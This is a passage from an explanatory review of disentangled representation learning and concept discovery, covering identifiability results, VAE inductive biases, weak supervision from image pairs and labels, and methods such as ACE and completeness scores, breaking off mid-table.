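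The proof constructs such functions by turning any independent variables into normal ones, rotating them and turning them back. Suppose position and scale are both uniform between 0 and 1, and one image has the values (0.9, 0.5):

1. Replace each value with its quantile, the share of cases below it. For uniform variables, nothing changes.
2. Find the points on the standard normal curve with those quantiles: (1.28, 0).
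3. Rotate by 45 degrees: (0.91, −0.91).
4. Convert back to quantiles, and from these to the original scale: (0.82, 0.18).

If the scale rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while the position stays the same, the new code becomes (0.86, 0.23). Both numbers change even though only one factor did. Over the whole dataset, the two numbers are still independent and uniform.

The theorem implies that no method can find the true factors for every possible generating process from the distribution of the images alone. If a method returns the right code for one process, another process produces the same distribution of images but has factors that are completely entangled in that code. A larger dataset would not help, because the distributions are identical. Specialists had known of similar results since Hyvärinen and Pajunen's 1999 work on nonlinear independent component analysis, a method for recovering independent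 sources from a mixture.

The theorem does not rule out a method that succeeds on the processes that produce real data. Locatello and colleagues say that real data may have structure that a suitable inductive bias (a built-in preference for some solutions over others) could exploit. In the example, the decoder for u has to undo a rotation before generating any output, so a method that favors decoders without this step would choose z. But this preference has to be built into the method, and it has to match the structure of the data.

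### The study of 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to find out whether existing methods had such a preference. They combined six methods (β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and three related ones) with seven datasets, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, which determine the network's initial weights and other chance elements of training. The datasets included dSprites, Shapes3D and three harder versions of dSprites, such as one with noisy backgrounds. All the models had the same architecture and ten latent coordinates, and the researchers scored them against the true factors using six measures of disentanglement.

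Method alone explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. A lucky run with a poor setting often scored higher than an unlucky run with a good one, and no method was consistently best. Chen and colleagues had described β-TCVAE as fairly robust to its random starting point, but they had measured its disentanglement scores on only two datasets.

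As the penalty grew stronger, the total correlation of codes drawn at random from each image's cloud generally fell, so the methods did achieve what their penalties measure. But researchers usually represent an image by the centre of its cloud, the mean μ, and the total correlation of the means rose. The only exception was a method that penalises correlation between the means directly. Random noise in the codes can hide dependence between the means. If two means each have a variance of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.8, adding independent noise with a variance of 0.8 to each reduces the correlation to 0.16.

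The large effect of the seed would matter less if people could recognise a good run. Locatello and colleagues tried four quantities that need no labels, but neither the reconstruction error, the KL penalty, the ELBO nor the total correlation reliably predicted the disentanglement scores. They also tried choosing the method and penalty strength on a dataset with known factors and reusing those settings elsewhere. The table shows how often the chosen settings did at least as well as a randomly selected model.

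| Where the settings were tested | Did at least as well as a random model |
|---|---|
| Same dataset, same measure, new seed | 80.7% |
| Same dataset, different measure | 62.6% |
| Different dataset, same measure | 59.3% |
| Different dataset, different measure | 54.9% |

Chance would give about 50%, so good settings hardly transfer. Even when they do, the user still has to pick a seed. In practice, these "unsupervised" methods therefore need labels to choose which model to keep.

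Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that a different architecture or a wider range of penalties might have changed the ranking of the methods. The longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that a representation can count as disentangled by one measure but not by another. Neither limitation makes it easier to choose a model without labels. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (Lang, Rahman and Liu, 2026) still recommends training several VAEs, matching up their coordinates and combining the results, because a single run may be hard to reproduce.

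### Why VAEs often find the factors anyway

If VAE training favored no particular rotation of the code, it would almost never find the right one. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, trace VAEs' partial success to the shape of the clouds. They show that the ELBO would be the same for every rotation if the clouds could have any shape. But standard VAEs use a separate bell curve for each coordinate, so a cloud can be longer along one axis than another but not tilted. VAE designers probably made this choice for computational convenience, hence the "accident" in the title.

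The effect depends on the decoder's Jacobian, a matrix in which column j lists how much each pixel changes when coordinate j increases slightly. Rolínek and colleagues give an example with two latent coordinates, x and y, and three pixels. The columns are (4, −3, 5) and (1, 1, −1), so x changes the image much more than y does. If the code contains independent noise with standard deviations σx and σy, the expected squared error in the image is

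50σx² + 3σy²

where 50 and 3 are the squared lengths of the columns. Reducing the noise raises the KL penalty, which contains −log σ² for each coordinate. A fixed penalty therefore fixes the product σxσy, and the question is how to divide the noise between the coordinates. The best division gives little noise to x and much more to y, and the error is then 2√(50 × 3) = 24.5 times σxσy.

Rotating the code by 45 degrees makes each new coordinate a mix of x and y, so both coordinates affect the image considerably and neither can tolerate much noise.

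| Code | Squared column lengths | Lowest error, in units of σxσy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 and 3 | 24.5 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 30.5 and 22.5 | 52.4 |
| Rotated by about 5 degrees, making the columns perpendicular | 50.3 and 2.7 | 23.2 |

In general, the error is lowest when the columns are perpendicular, or orthogonal, because the product of their lengths is then smallest. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the same axes by taking the direction in which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. A VAE does something similar near each image, but the directions can change from one image to the next.

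Rolínek and colleagues tested this explanation by allowing tilted clouds. On dSprites, the average disentanglement score fell from 0.33 for β-VAE to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of an ordinary autoencoder with no noise or prior. The decoder's columns also became much less orthogonal. This is strong evidence that the restriction matters, although even 0.33 is a low score on a scale from 0 to 1. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019) uses the same explanation as the basis for a method of choosing among models without labels.

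The PCA argument does not favor particular axes when two factors change the image equally strongly. If two perpendicular columns both have a squared length of 10, they keep that length and stay perpendicular after any rotation, and the error does not change. For example, moving the heart slightly right or slightly up changes about the same number of pixels, so the argument gives little reason to prefer horizontal and vertical axes to diagonal ones.

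Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *Embrace the Gap*, make the preference for orthogonality exact in one limiting case. As the decoder's noise approaches zero, and if the encoder is flexible enough, the ELBO approaches

log p(x) − c, where c = Σⱼ log(length of column j) − log(volume spanned by the columns)

The quantity c is zero if the columns are orthogonal and positive otherwise. It comes from *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021), which proposed orthogonal columns to express the idea that each factor influences the data separately. In the three-pixel example, c is 0.06 for the original code and 0.82 after the 45-degree rotation. Both codes give the images the same probability, but the VAE objective favours the original code.

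The proof requires the code to have as many coordinates as the image has pixels, which is not how people use VAEs. Reizinger and colleagues nevertheless found the predicted behaviour on images of simple shapes, where a plain VAE recovered horizontal position, vertical position, size and colour with correlations between 0.93 and 0.996 with the true values. They had left out shape, because it is discrete, and rotation, because of symmetries. They suspect that the VAE succeeded because their data fitted the orthogonality assumption, and that the datasets in the study by Locatello and colleagues did not fit it. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) also derives necessary and sufficient conditions for disentanglement on the decoder's derivatives, and shows that untilted clouds promote these conditions only on average.

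*Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement* (2022) instead attributes disentanglement to the data and the way the reconstruction loss measures distances between images, rather than to the special penalties. These distances happen to correlate with the factors that the makers of the dataset chose. The experiment with tilted clouds counts against the strongest version of this claim, since the scores fell even though the images stayed the same. But under both explanations, success depends on how the factors affect the pixels, which a user with unlabelled data cannot check.

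### When orthogonality is enough

Preferring orthogonal columns helps only if the true factors have them and no wrong code does. The second condition can fail. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) describes exceptional wrong solutions whose columns are also orthogonal, and proves only a weaker form of identifiability. In a simple case, position and scale are both normally distributed and change the image equally strongly in perpendicular directions. The code rotated by 45 degrees then also has the right distribution and orthogonal columns.

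In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) prove full identifiability under further assumptions. They treat a factor as something with its own separate effect on the data, a property they call functional orthogonality. The decoder must be smooth and invertible, and the columns of its Jacobian must be orthogonal at every point.

They also assume there is no "purely joint variation", their term for an interaction between factors that is invisible when the factors vary one at a time. For example, suppose the angle between the axes of two possible decoders for the same images is u₁ × u₂ at each point (u₁, u₂). Starting from (0, 0), the angle stays at zero unless both coordinates change.

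Under these conditions, Simon and colleagues prove two results:

- If the factors are independent and at most one is normally distributed, the data determine them up to their order and a separate rescaling of each.
- If the factors depend on one another, the same conclusion holds as long as every combination of their values is possible, within a bounded range.

The rescaling may be nonlinear, but it must be smooth and invertible, so each coordinate always rises or always falls with its factor. This rules out a coordinate along which the heart goes from small to large to medium, which would be perfectly disentangled but unreadable.

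Simon and colleagues illustrate the requirement about combinations with the position of a ball on a rectangular field. The coordinates can be the ball's distances along the two sides, or its distance and direction from a fixed point. Both systems have orthogonal axes, but only the first meets the requirement on a rectangle. Any position along one side can occur with any position along the other, while the possible distances from the fixed point depend on the direction. If the field were a section of a ring, such as a bend in a running track, distance and direction would meet the requirement instead. Which system meets it therefore depends on the range of the data, even if people would describe both fields in the same way.

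The result is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which allows any decoder. A rotated code needs a different decoder to reproduce the same images, and the result's assumptions exclude that decoder. Researchers now have a precise list of conditions that are sufficient for separating factors without labels. dSprites does not meet all of them, because shape is not continuous and a square looks the same after a quarter turn.

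Simon and colleagues tested the theory with 720 normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that give every input an exact probability. The data came from artificial processes with three, six or nine factors. Flows without an orthogonality penalty modelled the data well but failed to recover the factors. The penalty greatly improved recovery, often making it nearly perfect, and worked about as well for dependent factors as for independent ones.

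They also repeated the experiment of removing the preference from a VAE, this time by replacing the bell curves with a flexible flow. The scores below are mutual information gaps, which compare the most informative coordinate for each factor with the second most informative. The maximum score is 1.

| Model | dSprites | Shapes3D |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| FactorVAE | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.18 | 0.29 |
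| β-VAE with flexible clouds | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The more flexible model should be able to match the independent prior at least as well, yet its scores are far lower, so independence is not sufficient. Independence probably still contributes, because the methods that penalise total correlation have higher averages than β-VAE. However, the differences among the three standard models are small compared with the variation between seeds. All three also score low, so even with the right kind of preference, a VAE on a simple benchmark is far from the perfect recovery in the theorem.

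Simon and colleagues regard enforcing orthogonality in large models as an open problem. *From Core to Detail* (Galperin and Köthe, 2026) makes progress on it by estimating the orthogonality penalty from random samples, though training still takes about 2.5 times as much computation as for an ordinary flow. On CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, up to 150 of the model's features reappeared when it was retrained with a different seed, compared with at most 16 for tuned versions of β-VAE and none for ordinary flows. Some of the features correspond to recognisable properties, such as head pose or gaze direction.

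This is a large improvement on the instability that Locatello and colleagues found, but stable factors can still be wrong. Galperin and Köthe make this distinction and aim only for stability, because nobody knows the true factors of a photograph. They also suspect that perfectly orthogonal models with independent coordinates cannot represent every distribution, so they apply the penalty softly, which makes the features more orthogonal but loses some accuracy.

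*Diverse Dictionary Learning* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what the data still determine when such strong assumptions fail, based on which latent variables affect which parts of the observation. For any two groups of measurements, it proves that one can separate the variables affecting both groups from those affecting only one. If these patterns of influence are varied enough, one can recover every variable individually. In practice, this means preferring models in which each latent variable affects few measurements. This should help most when factors act on different parts of the data, and less for the heart, whose position, scale and orientation all affect largely the same pixels.

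Even a model that meets every assumption may return different factors from those a person had in mind. Suppose the images show rectangles of different widths and heights, centred on the same point. Changing the width moves the left and right edges, and changing the height moves the top and bottom edges, so the two factors have orthogonal effects. Someone might instead want to describe each rectangle by its width and area, which contain the same information. But increasing the width at a fixed area also reduces the height, so its effect overlaps with that of changing the area. A method based on orthogonality would return width and height, and the person would have to calculate the area from them.

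## What does weak supervision add to a generative model?

Pairs of images can rule out the rotated code from the impossibility argument, which single unlabelled images cannot do. For example, two pictures might show the same heart, with the heart one unit further to the right in the second. In the true code, position changes by 1 and scale stays the same. In the code rotated by 45 degrees, u₁ changes by 0.71 and u₂ by −0.71. Training that allows only one coordinate to differ between the two images therefore rules out the rotated code but not the true one. This is a form of weak supervision, which means any information short of full concept annotations. Nobody has to label either image or specify what changed.

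### When pairs are enough

Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, prove that such pairs can determine the factors. In their model, an image arises from several independent factors. Its partner keeps some of the values and draws new ones for the other k factors. The proof has four main conditions:

- The factors are continuous, and the new values come from the same distributions as the old ones.
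- The function that turns factors into images is smooth and invertible, and so is its inverse.
- The learner has unlimited pairs and knows k, but not which factors changed.
- The set of shared factors varies between pairs, so that for every factor there are two possible sets with only that factor in common.

Any model that satisfies the same constraints and reproduces the distribution of pairs recovers the factors, though possibly in a different order and with each one rescaled separately.

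To see why the last condition matters, suppose the factors are position, scale and orientation. Some pairs share scale and orientation, while others share position and orientation. A coordinate that stays the same in both kinds of pair cannot depend on position or scale, so it must depend on orientation alone. If position were the only factor that changed, we could not tell from the pairs whether the model had mixed up scale and orientation.

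As worded, this condition excludes pairs with a single change once there are more than three factors. With four factors, a single change leaves three unchanged, and any two sets of three share at least two factors. But three such sets can have just one factor in common, so the argument should extend to pairs with a single change.

### Ada-GVAE and Ada-ML-VAE

In practice, k is usually unknown and may vary from pair to pair. Locatello and colleagues therefore let the model estimate which coordinates the two images share. Each training step works as follows:

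1. Encode both images, which gives two bell curves for each coordinate.
2. For each coordinate i, compute the KL divergence δᵢ between the two curves.
3. Set the threshold τ halfway between the largest and the smallest divergence.
4. Treat every coordinate with δᵢ < τ as shared, and replace its two curves with an average.
5. Draw a code for each image, decode both, and adjust the networks using the β-VAE objective, summed over the two images.

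Suppose the four coordinates have divergences of 0.02, 0.05, 3.1 and 0.04. The threshold is (3.1 + 0.02) / 2 = 1.56.

| Coordinate | Divergence | Treatment | Input to the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | Shared | A draw from the same averaged curve for both images |
| 2 | 0.05 | Shared | A draw from the same averaged curve for both images |
| 3 | 3.1 | Changed | A draw from each image's own curve |
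| 4 | 0.04 | Shared | A draw from the same averaged curve for both images |

The decoder can now use only coordinate 3 to distinguish the two images. If coordinate 2 also encodes a little of the heart's position, averaging removes the difference between the two images' values of coordinate 2, and the reconstructions get worse. Training therefore favours encoding position entirely in coordinate 3.

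The two versions of the method differ in how they average. Suppose the curves for coordinate 2 have means of 0.5 and 0.6 and both have a variance of 0.1, which gives the divergence of 0.05. Ada-GVAE averages the means and the variances, giving a mean of 0.55 and a variance of 0.1. Ada-ML-VAE multiplies the two curves, which gives the same mean but a variance of 0.05. When the variances differ, Ada-ML-VAE also gives more weight to the narrower curve. The names come from two older methods, the group VAE and the multi-level VAE, which average in the same ways but require advance knowledge of which factors the images share.

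The threshold is a rule of thumb. Locatello and colleagues write that it always finds the right number of changes if the encoder is already disentangled, but this seems too strong. If the second divergence were 1.2 instead of 0.05, the threshold would still be 1.56, and the method would treat that coordinate as shared even though it had probably changed. A large change in one factor can hide a smaller change in another. The rule also fails if every factor changes, because the smallest divergence will still fall below the threshold.

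### How well the pairs worked

Locatello and colleagues trained 6,000 weakly supervised models and compared them with 9,000 unsupervised ones. They used dSprites, Shapes3D, Cars3D (images of cars), SmallNORB (photographs of toys) and MPI3D (images of a real robot arm). The table shows median scores on DCI Disentanglement, which is high when each coordinate helps predict only one factor. The number of redrawn factors varied randomly between pairs.

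| Dataset | Best of six unsupervised methods | Ada-ML-VAE | Ada-GVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 30.4% | 29.4% | 47.9% |
| Shapes3D | 70.9% | 94.0% | 94.6% |
| Cars3D | 27.8% | 45.6% | 54.0% |
| SmallNORB | 32.7% | 34.1% | 33.8% |
| MPI3D | 28.7% | 28.5% | 40.1% |

Ada-GVAE clearly improved on the unsupervised methods on every dataset except SmallNORB. Its near-perfect score on Shapes3D was unusual, though, and it still scored below 50% on dSprites. These datasets do not meet the theorem's conditions because their recorded factors take discrete values. Locatello and colleagues also suggest that VAEs struggle to reconstruct the very detailed or very small objects in SmallNORB and MPI3D.

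The models usually did best with β = 1, the ordinary VAE penalty. This suggests that the improvement came from the image pairs rather than from a stronger penalty on the latent code. Performance was best when the two images differed in only one factor, and it fell towards that of a β-VAE as they shared fewer factors.

Pairs also let researchers recognise a good training run without labels, because a low reconstruction loss after averaging tends to go with a well-disentangled code. Locatello and colleagues selected their models by this loss, and the models remained competitive with unsupervised ones even when those were selected using the true factors.

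Telling the algorithm which factor changed generally helped further, as long as no other factor had changed. If others had, this incomplete information made the older group methods considerably worse. A user who is unsure what else changed may therefore get better results by leaving the pairs unlabelled.

### What matched pairs, rankings and partial labels guarantee

*Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation* (2017) used labels that recorded which attribute changed between two images, but not by how much. It warned that a model trained this way might not separate all the factors. In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) divided disentanglement into two properties to work out what several kinds of supervision guarantee.

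Let zᵢ be the coordinate that should control factor sᵢ, and let z₋ᵢ and s₋ᵢ be all the other coordinates and factors. If s(z) gives the factors of the image generated from code z, the two properties are:

- **Consistency:** E‖sᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − sᵢ(zᵢ, z′₋ᵢ)‖² = 0. Redrawing the other coordinates never changes factor i.
- **Restrictiveness:** E‖s₋ᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − s₋ᵢ(z′ᵢ, z₋ᵢ)‖² = 0. Redrawing coordinate i never changes the other factors.

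A coordinate can be consistent with a factor without being restricted to it. Suppose a model draws a heart with scale z₁ and position z₁ + z₂. For the code (0.6, 0.1), the scale is 0.6 and the position is 0.7. Raising z₂ to 0.3 moves the heart to 0.9 but doesn't change its scale, so z₁ is consistent with scale. Raising z₁ to 0.8 instead enlarges the heart and also moves it to 0.9, so z₁ is not restricted to scale.

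| Supervision | Data for the factor "scale" | Guarantee for its coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted labelling | Images labelled with their scale | Consistency |
| Match pairing, scale shared | Two images with the same scale but other factors redrawn | Consistency |
| Match pairing, only scale changed | Two images that differ only in scale | Restrictiveness |
| Rank pairing | Two independently drawn images, and which heart is larger | Consistency |

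Labelling one factor therefore does not guarantee that the model will disentangle it. But if the data guarantee consistency for every factor, the model disentangles them all, because each factor then depends only on its own coordinate and changing one coordinate cannot affect the other factors. Guarantees also combine across datasets. For example, pairs that share scale and orientation, together with pairs that share scale and position, guarantee consistency for scale alone.

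Unlike the theorem about unlabelled pairs, these results allow discrete factors and factors that depend on one another. However, they require knowing which factor each pair shares. They also require that every factor can be recovered from the image, that the learned model matches the distribution of the supervised data exactly, and that any combination of factor values can be reached from any other by changing a few factors at a time.

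Shu and colleagues tested the theory with generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. Supervising a single factor generally produced the predicted property. When they supplied shared pairs, changed pairs or rankings for every factor, disentanglement was consistently high on five datasets, and by some measures higher than in a model trained with full labels.

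Across 864 models trained on Shapes3D, consistency and restrictiveness were strongly correlated, although neither implies the other. Shu and colleagues attribute the correlation to the models' inductive biases. They think it misled earlier researchers into believing that labels for a factor, or pairs of images that share its value, were enough to disentangle that factor.

### A few labelled examples

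Another option is to label all the factors for very few images. Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, trained over 52,000 models with either 100 or 1,000 labelled images. A hundred images are about 0.01% of dSprites.

The simplest use of these labels is to train many unsupervised models and pick the best. Two common disentanglement scores computed from 100 labelled images generally agreed well with their values on a large test set. A third, which requires training a classifier for each factor, was less reliable with so few examples. In Cars3D, for example, the type of car has 183 possible values, so most of them appear at most once in a sample of 100.

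The labels can also be part of the training objective. Locatello and colleagues rescale each factor to between 0 and 1, then add a loss that pulls the sigmoid of the corresponding coordinate's mean towards this value. In dSprites, where scale runs from 0.5 to 1, a heart of scale 0.7 has a target of 0.4. The loss is lowest when the coordinate's mean is −0.41, whose sigmoid is 0.4. The model still trains on the unlabelled images with the usual VAE objective.

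With 100 labels, training on them beat using them only for selection in 70.5% of comparisons. A model trained on the labelled images alone did worse than models that also used unlabelled data. The advantage of training on the labels largely survived when the labels were less precise:

| Type of label, 100 images | Share of comparisons won by training on the labels |
|---|---|
| Exact | 70.5% |
| Grouped into at most five values | 64.8% |
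| Each with a 10% chance of being random | 67.5% |
| Only two of the factors labelled | 50.0% |

Locatello and colleagues conclude that it is better to label more factors coarsely than fewer factors precisely. This seems like good advice, but they simulated random labeling errors, and human errors are often systematic. If annotators consistently call rufous bellies red, for example, the mistakes will not average out.

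### Auxiliary variables

Supervision does not have to describe the factors at all. The identifiable VAE of Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, uses an additional observation u, such as a class label or the time of recording. It replaces the fixed prior p(z) with one that depends on u:

p(z | u) = Πᵢ p(zᵢ | u)

The factors must be independent for each value of u, but their distributions must change with u. Suppose a camera records hearts on two days, and u is the day. On Monday, position and scale both have a variance of 1, so we can't detect a 45-degree rotation of these two factors. On Tuesday, position has a variance of 4 and scale a variance of 1. The rotated coordinates then each have a variance of 2.5, and their covariance is (1 − 4) / 2 = −1.5, which gives a correlation of −0.6. This rules out the rotation, because the factors must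 be independent on each day.

If Tuesday had changed only the average position and average scale, the rotated coordinates would still have been independent on both days. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that normally distributed factors cannot be fully separated when only their means change. Their theorem requires nk + 1 suitably different values of u, where n is the number of factors and k is now the number of quantities that describe each factor's distribution. Five factors whose means and variances both change need 5 × 2 + 1 = 11 values. Under further smoothness conditions, the model then recovers the factors up to their order and a separate transformation of each.

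In a test with five artificial signals divided into 40 time segments, the recovered signals had an average correlation of over 95% with the true ones, while an ordinary VAE, β-VAE and β-TCVAE all failed. Khemakhem and colleagues later withdrew their claim that the theorem also covers discrete observations because its proof contained an error. The underlying idea comes from Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner's *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018). They trained a classifier to distinguish real pairs of data and auxiliary variable from pairs in which they had randomised the auxiliary variable.

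Class labels can also help by showing which concepts each class has. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of a shark and a turtle. Both live in the ocean, but the shark is a sleek predator and the turtle has a shell. If the classes affect the concepts in sufficiently varied ways, comparing the two separates "shell" from the shark's concepts, and "predator" and "sleek body" from the turtle's. It doesn't necessarily separate "predator" from "sleek body", which would take further classes, such as a predator without a sleek body.

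### How weak is the supervision?

A pair carries less information than two fully labelled images, but it is not always easier to obtain. In the benchmark experiments, a program made the pairs by redrawing chosen factors, which requires already having a record of every factor. Kazhdan and colleagues also point out that weak supervision requires the user to know something about the factors.

Video is an easier source of image pairs, since neighbouring frames usually share most of their content. However, Locatello and colleagues note that the arm, the objects and the lighting may all change between two close frames of a robot at work. Other factors may never change. A film of one bird will show many poses but only one belly colour, so a model can't learn from it to separate belly colour from the bird's other permanent features. One could instead look for photographs of two birds that differ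 only in belly colour, but checking that everything else matches would take much the same work as annotating the concepts.

Pairs and rankings are most useful when people can compare things more easily than they can describe them. Shu and colleagues give the example of photographing different people in the same glasses, which is easier than defining labels for styles of glasses. It is also easier to say which of two objects is larger than to measure them. However, the few-labels study argues that labels are often easier to get, because crowd workers can supply a few hundred quickly, while video takes more computation and robots are slow to train. This argument holds only if people can recognise the factors in the data.

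The forms of supervision also differ in how much work remains after training. With unlabelled pairs, someone still has to identify which factor each coordinate represents. In the example with four coordinates, the third might represent position or scale, and if it represents position, it might rise as the heart moves left or as it moves right. In their experiments with Ada-ML-VAE, Kazhdan and colleagues therefore trained a supervised model to predict the concepts from the code. If the person who collects the pairs records which factor they share, the coordinate's factor is already known. Rankings also determine the coordinate's direction, and labels determine its values.

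Experiments can also provide supervision, because a researcher can choose an action to perform on an object and record the outcome. Muñoz-Gil, Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues (2026), in *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations*, train a VAE variant called VAIR on pairs of actions and outcomes. One encoder computes the means of the latent coordinates from an observation of the object. Another computes their variances from the action, so it can fill a coordinate with noise when the action's outcome does not depend on that coordinate. The decoder then predicts the outcome.

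The theory guarantees separation only for factors isolated by the overlaps between actions. In one test with four factors, one action's outcome depended on factors 1 and 2, and the other's depended on factors 2, 3 and 4. VAIR gave factor 2 its own coordinate, as predicted, but partly mixed the others.

In a simulated physics experiment, each object had a mass m and a charge q. The actions were hitting the object with a heavier one and placing it in an electric field. The model learned coordinates representing m and q/m, rather than the mass and charge the researchers expected. An object's path in the electric field depends only on the ratio q/m, so an object with charge 6 and mass 2 moves just like one with charge 3 and mass 1. The researchers could recognise the ratio because they knew the physics and could plot each coordinate against the true mass and charge.

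Controlling the actions was not enough to separate the factors if something else also affected the outcome. When Muñoz-Gil and colleagues added a strong magnetic field that was not one of the actions, each outcome depended on both mass and charge, and each coordinate became a mixture of the two.

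## Can concepts be discovered inside a trained classifier without labels?

TCAV only tests concepts that an analyst has thought of. If a network recognises basketball games by the players' jerseys, an analyst who tests "ball", "hoop" and "court" will not discover this. Automatic discovery methods instead search the network's activations for groups or directions that could be concepts. They need no concept labels, although the classifier learned from class labels.

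### Clustering pieces of images

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, introduced a method called ACE, which explains one class at a time:

1. Collect images of the class, such as police vans. Fifty were enough in their experiments.
2. Cut each image into segments three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces. Large pieces may contain whole objects, and small ones parts or textures.
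3. Resize each piece to fill the network's input, and record its activations at a late layer.
4. Cluster the pieces by the distance between their activations, and discard those that fit their cluster poorly.
5. Treat each cluster as a set of concept examples and compute its TCAV score.

Asphalt appears in almost every photograph of a police van, so its pieces form a cluster. Grass that appears in only one photograph does not form a cluster, and step 4 should remove it.

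When Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to an image classifier, the most important concept for the basketball class was the jersey, not the ball. They looked at 50 of the training images and found a jersey in 48.

ACE's clusters also look coherent to people. Thirty participants could identify the odd piece out 99% of the time, compared with 97% for concepts labelled by hand. But when they had to describe a cluster in one word, only 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head".

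A plausible name can also be wrong. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern. An automatic method had described the most active concept as "candles, burning, flame, fire, fires", but the concept responded to very dark images.

ACE can only find concepts that it can cut out of an image. It would probably never find the scale or position of a heart in dSprites, because it cuts out the heart and resizes it, which removes both.

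### Searching for a sufficient set

A list of important concepts may still leave out much of what the network uses. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore measure whether a set of concepts is sufficient to recover the network's predictions. Each concept is a direction in the activation space. An image patch's score for a concept is the inner product of its activations with that direction, set to zero if it falls below a threshold. A small added network turns the scores back into activations, and the original network's remaining layers turn these into a prediction. The completeness score is

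η = (A_concepts − A_random) / (A_network − A_random)

Here A_concepts is the best accuracy achievable from the concept scores, A_network is the original network's accuracy, and A_random is the accuracy of random guessing. If these are 82%, 90% and 10%, completeness is (0.82 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.9.

Completeness is measured for a whole set of concepts because concepts that are useless individually can be sufficient together. Suppose stripes and dots each appear in half of all images, independently, and the label is "yes" if exactly one of them is present. Knowing only whether an image has stripes gives 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, so the completeness of "stripes" is 0. Adding "dots" raises it to 1. Yeh and colleagues point out that TCAV might miss such concepts because it measures only the effect of a tiny step in one direction.

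The method searches for directions that maximise accuracy. An extra term in the objective favours directions that are close to their most similar patches and different from one another. A second method, ConceptSHAP, then divides the completeness score among the concepts by averaging how much each one adds over all possible orders of adding them. In the example, whichever concept is added second adds 1, so each receives 0.5.

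Yeh and colleagues tested the search on drawings containing up to 15 shapes, of which only five affected the labels. Participants identified all five shapes from the patches most similar to each direction, compared with an average of 3.9 with PCA and 3.0 with ACE. The test was favourable because the relevant concepts were separate objects in separate places.

On film reviews, four concepts had a completeness of 0.97, but their meanings are less distinct. Two of them are negative. One contains direct criticism such as "worst" and "awful", and the other expresses negativity with words such as "not" and "doesn't". A third seems to cover the plot without clear praise or criticism, although adding its phrases to reviews made the predictions more positive.

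### Why sufficiency does not settle the meaning

Suppose a network's scores for stripes and dots are a and b. The scores a + b and b − a contain the same information, since anyone can recover a and b from them. If the added network can use any function of the scores, both pairs are equally complete, but only a and b match the words "stripes" and "dots".

*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka et al., 2026) proves a general version of this. Concepts that allow an exact reconstruction of the activations are complete, regardless of what they mean. An approximate reconstruction also limits how incomplete the concepts can be, if the later layers do not amplify small errors too much. The guarantee covers PCA, clustering and sparse autoencoders, though these can return different concepts for the same network. Kůr and colleagues conclude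 that meaning has to be evaluated separately.

Yeh and colleagues' threshold and extra term favour some directions over others, but they help only if they suit the data, as with the built-in biases of a VAE.

Class labels do not remove the ambiguity either. A classifier's last layer multiplies the embedding, its final list of activations, by a list of weights for each class. If the embedding is (2, 1) and the weights for "zebra" are (3, 4), the zebra score is 6 + 4 = 10. A second network could replace the first coordinate of the embedding with the sum of both, which gives (3, 1), and subtract each class's first weight from its second, which gives (3, 1) for "zebra". The zebra score is still 9 + 1 = 10. The two networks make identical predictions for every image, but the second network's first coordinate mixes the two original coordinates.

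This is a milder form of the ambiguity in unlabelled generative learning, where the impossibility theorem allows nonlinear mixtures. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) shows that if two classifiers of this kind always give the same probabilities, and their class weights are diverse enough, their embeddings differ only by an invertible linear transformation. *DSReg* (2026) cites a similar result for encoders that learn by predicting one observation's embedding from another's. When the factors are normally distributed, these encoders recover them up to a rotation, so the 45-degree mixture of position and scale remains possible.

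### Undoing a linear mixture

Leemann and colleagues therefore treat discovery as the problem of undoing a linear mixture. Let z be the list of true factors behind an image, and e its embedding. They assume that

e = Dz

where D is an unknown invertible matrix. The task is to find a matrix M for which Me contains the original factors, up to their order and a separate rescaling of each. For example, suppose z = (0.8, 0.2) gives the wall and floor colours, and the two neurons compute e₁ = z₁ + 0.5z₂ and e₂ = 0.5z₁ + z₂. The embedding is then (0.9, 0.6). Anyone who knew D could solve for the colours, but the analyst has only the embeddings and the network. Leemann and colleagues give conditions under which four methods succeed:

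| Method | Condition on the factors | Condition on the encoding | Condition on the images |
|---|---|---|---|
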